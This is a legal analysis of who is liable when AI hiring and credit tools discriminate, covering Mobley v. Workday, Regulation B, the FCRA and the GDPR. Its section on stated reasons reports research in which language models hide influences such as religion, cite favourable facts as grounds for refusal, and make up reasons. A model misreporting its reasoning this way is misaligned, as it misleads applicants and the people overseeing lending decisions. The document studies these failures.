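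Bias also depends on the task. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that convert a CV and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Those models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%, which is close to the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found with chat models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models three separate hiring questions about identical CVs, beginning with how qualified the candidate is. A model's bias need not be the same on all three.

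*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes the effect of an audit's design as comparable to that of demographic bias. If so, a researcher could accidentally or deliberately make a model look biased or fair by choosing a different prompt.

Large samples don't fix this. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of Black and white CVs for each model. If a model treated the two CVs differently in 5% of pairs, the margin of error on the overall gap would be only about 0.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a preference too small to concern a court, such as callback rates of 50% and 49.5%, which give a ratio of 0.99. The precision also applies only to the prompt that the researchers used.

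The recent evidence therefore suggests that names can affect language models' judgements, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict without testing the actual tool. It doesn't support a general claim that language models favour or disfavour a particular group.

### What an audit can prove in court

An applicant can cite a published audit to make a claim of discrimination plausible enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. The audit won't prove the first step of a disparate-impact case, because it almost certainly used a different prompt, job and set of applicants. The best evidence is the employer's records of who applied and who advanced. An expert can use them to calculate selection rates without access to the model, even after the developer has withdrawn it. But the employer holds these records, and a rejected applicant usually sees only their own rejection.

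An employer can't excuse an unequal screening stage by balancing the numbers later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982, available on FindLaw), about 54% of Black candidates passed a written exam for promotion, against nearly 80% of white candidates. The employer then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because Title VII protects the individuals the exam kept out. An employer whose hiring tool filters out too many women therefore can't rely on its interviewers to correct the imbalance.

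For the second step, the employer needs evidence that the ranking relates to the job. The Guidelines accept evidence that scores predict job performance, that the test's content represents the work, or that the test measures a trait important to the work. A language model's general reading of a CV is hard to defend on content, since reading a welder's CV doesn't test welding. The employer could instead run old applications through the tool and compare the scores with later performance reviews. But the employer has no reviews for the applicants it turned away, just as a lender has no results for the borrowers it refused. It would also have to repeat at least part of the comparison after a significant change to the model or prompt.

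Language models may help applicants most at the third step. Finding a fairer alternative to a written exam once meant designing and trying out a new exam. An expert with access to the applications can now test hundreds of prompts in a day. In the example above, telling the model to ignore gaps raises the number of women from 42 to 53. The applicant must still show that the new ranking is equally good at finding capable workers.

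Title VII limits how an employer can fix the problem. It prohibits adjusting test scores by race or sex, so the tool can't add points for women. Rewriting an instruction that applies to everyone is different. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results, but said employers may consider fairness to all groups when designing a test, before anyone takes it. That suggests auditing a hiring tool before using it on real applicants.

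The Justice Department now takes a stricter view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts agreed, an employer that replaced its prompt after an audit found a disparity could be sued by the group that had done better under the old prompt. Some employers would prefer not to test. The Office's position is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact case, under which Congress made employers liable for refusing a less unequal alternative.

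### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC later decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Its only Democratic commissioner objected, pointing to the growing use of AI in hiring, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

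The Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 went further by interpreting Title VII as targeting only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would have to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar procedures would count as job-related from the start. Almost any CV-ranking model would meet that standard, perhaps even one that only matches keywords.

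The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion has a serious argument behind it, because the Supreme Court has warned that impact liability without safeguards could push employers towards racial quotas. But in *Griggs* the Court found a violation even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that the facts of that case still carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Its opinion doesn't bind courts, though Crowell & Moring expects employers to borrow its arguments. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, which comes under a different statute.

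Then in July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex (Olson and Savage 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Those reports have helped the agency decide whom to investigate, though they don't show how a hiring tool treated applicants. Ten days later OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules.

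The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines, including the four-fifths benchmark. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. There was no public sign of a final rule by early December. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that employers would still be liable under the statute but would lose the accepted method of proving that a test is job-related. Courts might still use the Guidelines' principles.

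On October 19, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute about race in middle school admissions, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Court will consider the role of disparate impact evidence and that its decision could affect employment law.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has revised a binding rule, Regulation B, to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The agency had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports that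 fair housing groups and two companies, one of which helps lenders find bias in machine-learning models, sued over the change in May. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor expects no decision until after the last briefs are filed on January 12, 2027.

As a result, if the bank's language model refuses a disproportionate number of Black applicants for personal loans, and nobody intended it, that effect no longer violates federal credit rules. A rejected mortgage applicant may still have a case under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that law in 2015.

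### What applicants and states can still do

Applicants can still sue privately under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC and can generally sue after the agency closes it, but they lose a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records. An applicant who wins a disparate-impact claim can get back pay and court orders, but not damages for emotional distress or punitive damages, so lawyers have less reason to take a small case.

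Some lawsuits over AI hiring tools are going ahead. Smith Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* describes *Harper v. Sirius XM*, a proposed class action in Michigan alleging that an AI applicant-tracking system perpetuated racial bias. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) explains that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a software supplier, the judge in June 2026 allowed a claim that employment gaps may act as a proxy for disability.

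Several states and cities have meanwhile added rules of their own:

| Place | Main rule for automated hiring | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Existing discrimination law covers automated tools; employers keep the data for four years; bias testing, or its absence, can count as evidence | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois | No use of AI that has the effect of discriminating; no use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group; notice to applicants | In force since January 2026 |
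| Colorado | A broad 2024 law on high-risk AI, including a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Postponed to June 2026, then revised in 2026 |
| New York City | Independent bias audit within the past year, published results and notice to applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |

California and Illinois laws offer applicants the most direct substitute for federal enforcement because they prohibit discriminatory effects without requiring proof of intent. Illinois expressly includes generative AI in its definition of AI. California's rule on records addresses the problem that employers hold the evidence. Colorado has revised its 2024 law, so employers can't rely on summaries of the original version.

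New York City's law is the only one of the four built around a published audit, but it sets no minimum ratio. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city defines that condition narrowly, so employers can often argue that a person made the real decision. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

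The city's method also fits language models poorly. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, although their instructions and applicants may have differed. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. In the example above, that would give a ratio of about 0.70, even if the employer interviewed only the top few candidates and the ratio for interviews was 0.4.

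## Employer, agent or supplier: who answers for a discriminatory model

An applicant who can prove that a hiring tool discriminates still has to sue a company that the law covers. The employer is the obvious defendant, since it remains responsible for its own hiring. But one tool may screen applicants for hundreds of employers, and someone rejected by all of them might prefer to sue the company that made the tool.

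### Whom the statutes name

Title VII applies only to employers, employment agencies and labour organisations. The federal statutes on age and disability discrimination are limited in much the same way.

The definition of an employer covers those with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age claims, and "any agent" of such an employer. An employment agency is one that regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Labour organisations are mainly trade unions. The rules might apply to a union that used a model to decide which members to send to a building site.

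None of these definitions mentions software suppliers, so an applicant who sues a supplier has to show that its work brings it under one of the definitions.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, a finance degree and experience in IT support. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal trial judge Rita Lin recounts in her order of July 12, 2024, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard also rejected him for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

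The judge had dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting his case against the supplier, a position that Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls novel.

In the July order, Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and Workday only screened him. She also dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims, since knowing that a tool has an unequal effect isn't the same as intending that effect. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

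At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The order therefore decided a point of law, that a supplier can be an employer's agent and liable in its own right. It did not decide whether Workday is one or whether its tools discriminate, and Workday denies the allegations. The main rulings since then have also left those facts open:

| Date | What the judge decided | What remained open |
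|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2025 | Mobley could invite other older applicants to join his age claim | Whether their cases are similar enough to stay together |
| July 29, 2025 | The group includes people screened with HiredScore, a product line Workday bought in 2024 | Whether differences between the algorithms matter |
| March 6, 2026 | Job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims about age | The California claims and one disability claim, which the plaintiffs could rewrite |
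| June 22, 2026 | The rewritten California and disability claims could proceed | Whether the facts alleged in them are true |

The May 2025 ruling let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into, so Bloomberg Government's headline, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, is slightly wrong. The judge required only "substantial allegations" that the applicants were in a similar position (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday can later ask the judge to break up the group. The case could still become very large, because Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Chang (2026) in *Algorithm as Agent* (Stanford Law Review Online). The number of people is much smaller, since Mobley alone made more than 100 applications.

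The employment lawyer Bussing sums up the March 2026 order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. That is fair on agency, but the ruling on age greatly affects the size of the case. Two federal appeals courts, covering other parts of the country, have held that the age statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. The judge disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in early July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. A higher court could still end the age claims later.

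The June ruling that let the claim about employment gaps and disability proceed was also narrow. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday argued only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add this theory, and the judge found that the plaintiff had permission. The plaintiffs also tried to add a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools to hire its own staff. The judge threw out both because she had not authorised them.

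### From delegation to agency

Lin's reasoning on agency has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An "employer" includes any agent to which an employer has delegated a function that employers traditionally perform.
2. Workday's customers delegated such a function, namely rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview.
3. Workday's software performed that function. It recommended some applicants and rejected others, and did more than mechanically apply the employer's criteria.
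4. Workday is therefore an agent, and liable as an employer.

The second and third premises are factual, and Mobley still has to prove them. Workday challenged the first on legal grounds, arguing that the words "any agent" make only employers liable for what their agents do. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states had held that individual supervisors are not liable as agents.

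Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, but addressed it anyway. The 1993 court had reasoned that Congress exempted small employers, so it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable. It also thought suing supervisors was unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay for their conduct will soon correct it. Workday, by contrast, is not an individual of limited means, and its customers allegedly don't have tight control over its tools.

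Workday also argued that this reading would make the separate category of employment agencies redundant. The court disagreed because agencies find candidates, while Workday allegedly decides which candidates to reject, and the statute has different rules for the two activities.

The judge put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. Suppose a supplier deliberately builds a tool that rejects everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. The employers have no discriminatory intent, so if the law doesn't cover the supplier, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

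This is a good reason to cover suppliers, but it doesn't quite fit the claims that survived. The employers could be liable for disparate impact even if they knew nothing, so for those claims the benefit of reaching the supplier is mainly practical. An applicant can bring one lawsuit instead of a hundred, against the company that can fix the tool.

In Lin's view, Workday's use of software instead of people makes no difference, because the legal test is what function the employer delegated, not how the agent carries it out. In a 1982 case, a court held a company that administered an employer's pensions liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men larger payments than women. If the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations, the law would have been easy to avoid.

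### The objection from *Loper Bright*

Two weeks before the July 2024 order, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. These changes might seem to remove the legal basis for the case against suppliers.

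Chang rightly argues that it hasn't, because the judge relied on the statute's text and earlier court decisions and never deferred to the EEOC. Chang adds that when Congress leaves a term such as "agent" undefined, the Supreme Court usually gives it its traditional common-law meaning. *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves, supports the same conclusion.

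However, the common-law meaning of "agent" poses a harder problem. Under the Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American case law, an agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both must consent. An employer can't see how Workday's algorithm ranks people, let alone control how it does so.

Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. The employer can override a result, change the settings, audit the output or end the contract. Control also doesn't have to extend to every judgement. A client can't tell an accountant how to exercise professional skill, but the accountant may still be the client's agent.

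Some of these powers are weak evidence of control, since any customer can cancel a subscription. The power to override a rejection or change the criteria is stronger evidence. The reply is also in tension with the order it defends, because Lin set the 1993 decision aside partly on the ground that Workday's customers did not closely control its tools. Mobley therefore has to show that customers control Workday enough to make it an agent, but not so much that it resembles a closely supervised employee. An outside accountant meets both conditions, so a software company probably can too, but the appeals court may not agree.

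Chang is also reassured that the judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers have arrived at the same test. Their agreement is weak support for it, because the regulators finished their rule after the judge's order and the lawyers were arguing for their client. Chang's answer to the software industry's complaint about cost is stronger, because staffing companies have operated under agency liability for decades.

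### How far delegation reaches

The test can be applied to general-purpose models, although nothing in *Mobley* so far has depended on one. Mobley's job applications go back to 2017, before companies could buy today's language models.

A hiring platform that rejects applicants by itself is the clearest case, because no one at the employer sees their applications. If recruiters review the platform's recommendations, Chang would look at how much the recruiters rely on those recommendations in practice. A recruiter who opens only the 20 highest-ranked applications out of 300 has let the software reject the other 280, even if the contract describes the ranking as advice.

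A company that builds a screening tool on somebody else's model is in much the same position. It chose the model, wrote the instructions and sold the result as a way to screen people. Its best defence would be that it only applies the employer's criteria. That might work for "must hold a forklift licence", but not for "strong communicator", because the model determines what counts as a strong communicator's CV. Employers buy language models to apply vague criteria like that, so the third premise may be easier to prove against these tools than against a keyword filter.

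The developer that only sells access to the model is the difficult case. Lin gave two examples of companies that are not agents because their products play no part in deciding whom to hire. One makes a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The other provides the email service an employer uses to send rejections.

A language model takes part in screening because it evaluates the CV. If function were the whole test, its developer would look more like Workday than like the maker of a spreadsheet. But the employer delegated its screening to the tool company, not to the developer, which only sold that company a general service. The employer may not know whose model it is using, and the developer may not know that the model is used for hiring. Under the common law, an agent can appoint a subagent to do part of its work for the principal,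 but the subagent must also agree to act for that principal. Selling the same service to everyone on standard terms is poor evidence of such an agreement.

Chang reaches the same result for developers that publish their models' weights. An employer that downloads such a model and runs it has delegated nothing to the developer. For models that developers run themselves, Chang's nearest example is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had received a false answer from ChatGPT and recognised the error within about 90 minutes. Chang reasons that the user kept the power to decide. But in that case one person checked one answer, so it is weak guidance for a model that scores 300 CVs, most of which nobody reads.

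A recruiter might also paste 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. The recruiter has then handed over a real part of the decision, with no separate tool company between the employer and the chatbot's developer. But the developer never agreed to screen anyone for that employer, so probably only the employer is liable. The developer's position would be different if it sold a hiring product under its own name or helped a large employer design its screening, because it would be doing what Workday allegedly did.

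### Aiding and abetting

Unlike Title VII, some state laws prohibit aiding or abetting employment discrimination, even by someone who isn't the employer's agent. California's prohibition applies to "any person", and New York and New Jersey have similar provisions.

In California, the applicant must show that the employer discriminated, that the supplier knew the employer's conduct was illegal, and that the supplier gave substantial help or encouragement. Mobley's claim failed on at least the first two points because he didn't name an employer that discriminated or allege anything about what Workday knew of its customers' conduct. Lin let him amend the claim.

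The wording easily covers a model developer, but the knowledge requirement protects it in most cases. A published audit that finds bias in a model doesn't show which employer is breaking the law. The developer might meet the requirement if it received a detailed complaint about a named employer and kept serving that employer. This route is most useful against a supplier that has ignored a specific warning.

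### California's wider definition of an agent

Since October 2025, California's hiring regulations have also defined an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly", to carry out a function the employer traditionally exercises, including through an automated decision system. The word "indirectly" fits a chain of suppliers better than the federal wording does, and is probably an applicant's best argument against a model developer. But the developer would still have to be acting on the employer's behalf.

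The June 2026 ruling makes California law much more important for suppliers that do count as agents. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman and colleagues report that the judge disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. She also let applicants from other states bring claims under California law, because they alleged that Workday designed its tools and carried out the screening from its California headquarters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also based in California, so a hiring product from any of them could face similar claims from across the country.

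### What a contract can shift

A contract between an employer and its supplier can settle who pays, but it can't take away the applicant's right to sue either of them. Employers have a particular reason to want such a contract, because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make others who share the blame contribute. Without a promise of indemnity, the employer may have to pay the whole amount.

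Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advise employers to review their suppliers' warranties, indemnities and duties to comply with the law, and their own rights to audit the tool. Chang considers such terms the normal way to share the risk and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 business customers.

A supplier's promise to indemnify an employer has limits. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment company pass the full cost of its violations of disability and fair housing law on to its architect, because that would weaken the company's incentive to obey the law. Another court could apply the same reasoning to hiring. An indemnity is also worth only what the supplier can pay. If a software company with $5 million serves 200 employers, and one bad update exposes them all to claims, it has $25,000 for each.

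A model developer's terms can require customers to take all responsibility for using the model legally, and a small company that builds a hiring tool on the model will usually have to accept them. That company, or the employer using its tool, may then have to pay for a bias that began in the model's training.

Audit rights may give an employer information that applicants can't get even in court. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. The data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A supplier that tests through its lawyers may therefore know much more about its tool's effects than the people suing it.

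### Who is liable in the European Union

The text of EU equality law looks broader than that of US law. The 2000 directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies to "all persons" in the public and private sectors, so an applicant does not have to show that a supplier meets an American-style definition of "employer". The directive covers selection criteria and recruitment, and it prohibits indirect discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate impact in US law.

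But the directive leaves the choice of remedies largely to the member states, whose laws may allow claims only against the employer. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2014 that a rejected applicant could claim compensation for discrimination only from the prospective employer, not from the recruitment firm that had handled the vacancy. Under that rule, the developer of a model inside a hiring tool would be even less likely to face such a claim.

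## The duty to give reasons for an automated decision

People turned down by a model usually can't tell whether the cause was discrimination, an error in their file or a fair judgement. Three sets of rules can help them find out. US credit law makes lenders state their reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets people see and correct reports that other companies sell about them. EU data protection law restricts decisions that computers make alone and gives people a right to an explanation.

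### What a US lender has to tell an applicant it refuses

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, the applicant can get the specific "principal reasons", either in the notice of refusal, called an adverse action notice, or on request. The lender can't just write that the applicant missed its passing score or fell short of its internal standards.

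Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a lender denies a loan because of the age of the applicant's car, it has to tell the applicant so, even if the applicant won't see the connection. In 2022 the CFPB took the position that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. That position was only guidance, but Regulation B itself makes no exception for complex models.

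The 2026 revision of Regulation B removed disparate impact from the rule but left the duty to give reasons in place. Besides disparate impact, the abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) mentions only the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the same changes.

Only a "creditor" must give these reasons, but the term includes anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, which might cover a company whose software decides who gets a loan. The term is much harder to apply to a developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model, for much the same reasons that such a developer is probably not an employer's agent.

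### A loan refused by a scorecard

Suppose a bank uses a points-based scorecard with a pass mark of 195, and an applicant for a personal loan scores 145. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented numbers, the result might be:

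| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment last year | 35 | 50 | 15 | 65 | 30 |
| Debt payments at 45% of income | 20 | 45 | 25 | 46 | 26 |
| Eight months in current job | 10 | 30 | 20 | 28 | 18 |
| Twelve years of credit history | 45 | 40 | none | 38 | none |
| One other recent credit application | 35 | 35 | none | 36 | 1 |
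| Total | 145 | 200 | | 213 | |

Both methods give the same three reasons: high debt, a short time in the job and a missed payment. The order differs because it depends on the comparison group. Anyone with the scorecard and the application can check the result. They can also see that the applicant needs all three reasons, because raising the debt and job points to the averages of those who just passed would bring the total only to 190.

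### The same loan refused by a language model

Suppose the bank instead gives the applicant's payslips, bank statements and covering letter to a language model and asks for a decision with reasons. The model recommends refusal, citing high debt and a short time in the job. These reasons resemble the scorecard's, but they are generated text and are not based on points that determined the decision. They may be right, but they may also leave out something that affected the decision, such as clumsy English in the covering letter.

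The bank can test the model's stated reasons by changing facts in the applicant's file. It could lower the debt payments to 30% of income and submit the application 20 times. If the model still refuses every time, that doesn't prove the stated reason false, because the scorecard would also still refuse this applicant. The bank would have to change several facts together, including ones the model never mentioned. It can do this for a sample of files but could hardly do it for every applicant.

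### Do a model's stated reasons match its decisions?

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. One of their tasks used 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They compared a model's decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, as in the name-swapping audits of hiring models. They counted the attribute as a hidden influence if it had a statistically significant effect on approvals and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

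A sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in that sentence, the model cited the ratio of debt to income as grounds for refusing one and treated the same ratio as acceptable in the other. A notice based on that refusal would have given the debt as the reason.

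The 12.4% figure may exaggerate the problem. The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so some decisions may have changed by chance and not because of religion. Models also often cited such attributes openly, which explains 83% of the model-attribute combinations that did not count as hidden influences. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

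A bank could instead have another model make the decision and use the language model only to explain it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests how accurately language models do this, using SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each fact pushed a prediction up or down. Across four datasets, a large Mistral model correctly described whether a fact had helped or hurt 89.7% of the time, and ranked facts correctly 80.5% of the time. On a German credit dataset, the figures were 81.0% and 72.3%.

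Across the models tested, 86% of the errors about which way a fact counted presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support that decision, the model made up a reason.

Even a true reason can be of little use if it leaves out another ground for refusal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) scored 141,750 explanations that 20 models gave for refusals under fixed rules. In one example, a family applying for US public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. A small Google model mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced them and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

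The leading commercial models did much better. In 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, they gave an explanation the applicant could in principle act on. But when there were at least four independent reasons, six of the nine test runs that used leading or reasoning models fell below 80%. These models were also given the exact rules, whereas a language model that makes its own lending decisions has no such rules to quote.

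Researchers don't agree on how to test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately represents what the model did. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a loan applicant has high debt and a recent bankruptcy, either of which would make a model refuse the loan, and the explanation cites only the debt. That explanation passes a test of whether the debt alone is enough for a refusal, but fails a test of whether removing the debt changes the decision.

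Shanklin and colleagues think an explanation's purpose can help decide which test to use. They applied this idea to a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in its notices, and found that the legal setting justified some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

### Would generated reasons satisfy the law?

Regulation B doesn't prohibit a lender from using a language model to write its reasons for a credit decision, and the reasons comply if they are accurate. But the model's text is not evidence that they are accurate. A lender that copies the text into a notice without testing it may happen to comply and would struggle to prove it. The regulation excuses some inadvertent errors in notices only if the lender has procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. A lender that never tests its model's reasons could hardly rely on this exception.

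If a loan officer read the file and reached their own view, the bank has a good argument that the officer's reasons are the ones that count. For decisions based on human judgement, the commentary refers to the factors that the person actually reviewed. People also misjudge their own motives, and the law has always had to accept that. But if the officer spent two minutes approving the model's draft, the real reasons for the refusal are the factors that influenced the model.

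It is probably safest to have the language model extract facts from the documents and let a scorecard decide. The reasons then come from the scorecard's points. The language model can still write the letter, but the bank should give it the ranked reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that when language models had to infer the ranking themselves, their rankings generally agreed poorly with a credit model's real drivers. Someone should also check the letters. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that a fluent but baseless reason can be more persuasive than the correct one, so an applicant may not think to question it.

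### The right to see and correct a report

Congress passed the FCRA in 1970, mainly with credit bureaus in mind. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes, which the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. Employers need an applicant's written permission to obtain a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

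These rights apply only to a "consumer report" from a "consumer reporting agency". Roughly, an agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports on them to others. A report is information from an agency about someone's credit, character, reputation or way of life that a customer uses or is expected to use for decisions such as lending or hiring. If a bank runs an applicant's own documents through a language model, the FCRA gives the applicant rights over any credit report in the file but probably not over the model's draft.

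In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring software company Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and California law. They claim that Eightfold secretly scored applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", according to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of scraping data from social media and other online sources. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the platform allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human saw their applications.

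If the scores are consumer reports, it may be enough for the plaintiffs to show that Eightfold ignored the required procedures. They don't have to prove that the scores were biased or wrong. For wilful violations, the FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss, which could add up to a large sum in a class action.

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, and is not a reporting agency. A 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, supports this defence. Fannie Mae, a mortgage finance company, licensed software to lenders for assessing borrowers, and the software wrongly indicated that a couple had been through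 a foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a reporting agency, because it supplied a tool that the lenders themselves used to evaluate borrowers.

The allegation about scraped data could decide the case, because a company that adds its own information about applicants looks more like a credit bureau than one that only processes their CVs. The CFPB would once have supported the plaintiffs too, but in 2025 it withdrew guidance that treated some third-party hiring scores as consumer reports. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the theory as one the lawsuit was testing, and by early December there was no public sign of a ruling on Eightfold's motion.

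Even if Kistler wins, the theory would be hard to use against a developer that only rents out a model. The developer does evaluate a CV in some sense, but it doesn't offer its service to supply reports on people, and it could also rely on *Zabriskie*. The risk is greater for a developer that sells its own hiring product. It might also be greater for a developer whose chatbot searches the web for a named candidate and writes a profile for a recruiter, because the chatbot then gathers outside information as well as evaluating it. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the developer regularly supplied such profiles for that purpose.

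### When a score is itself a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

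In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for banks to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score, and the bank, which had not calculated the score, would be unable to explain it.

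The same reasoning should cover a language model's drafts if loan officers nearly always approve them. It could also make a lending software company responsible if it scores applicants with data and methods it chose itself, as SCHUFA did. A model developer that processes files only on a bank's instructions is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, so the duty to explain stays with the bank.

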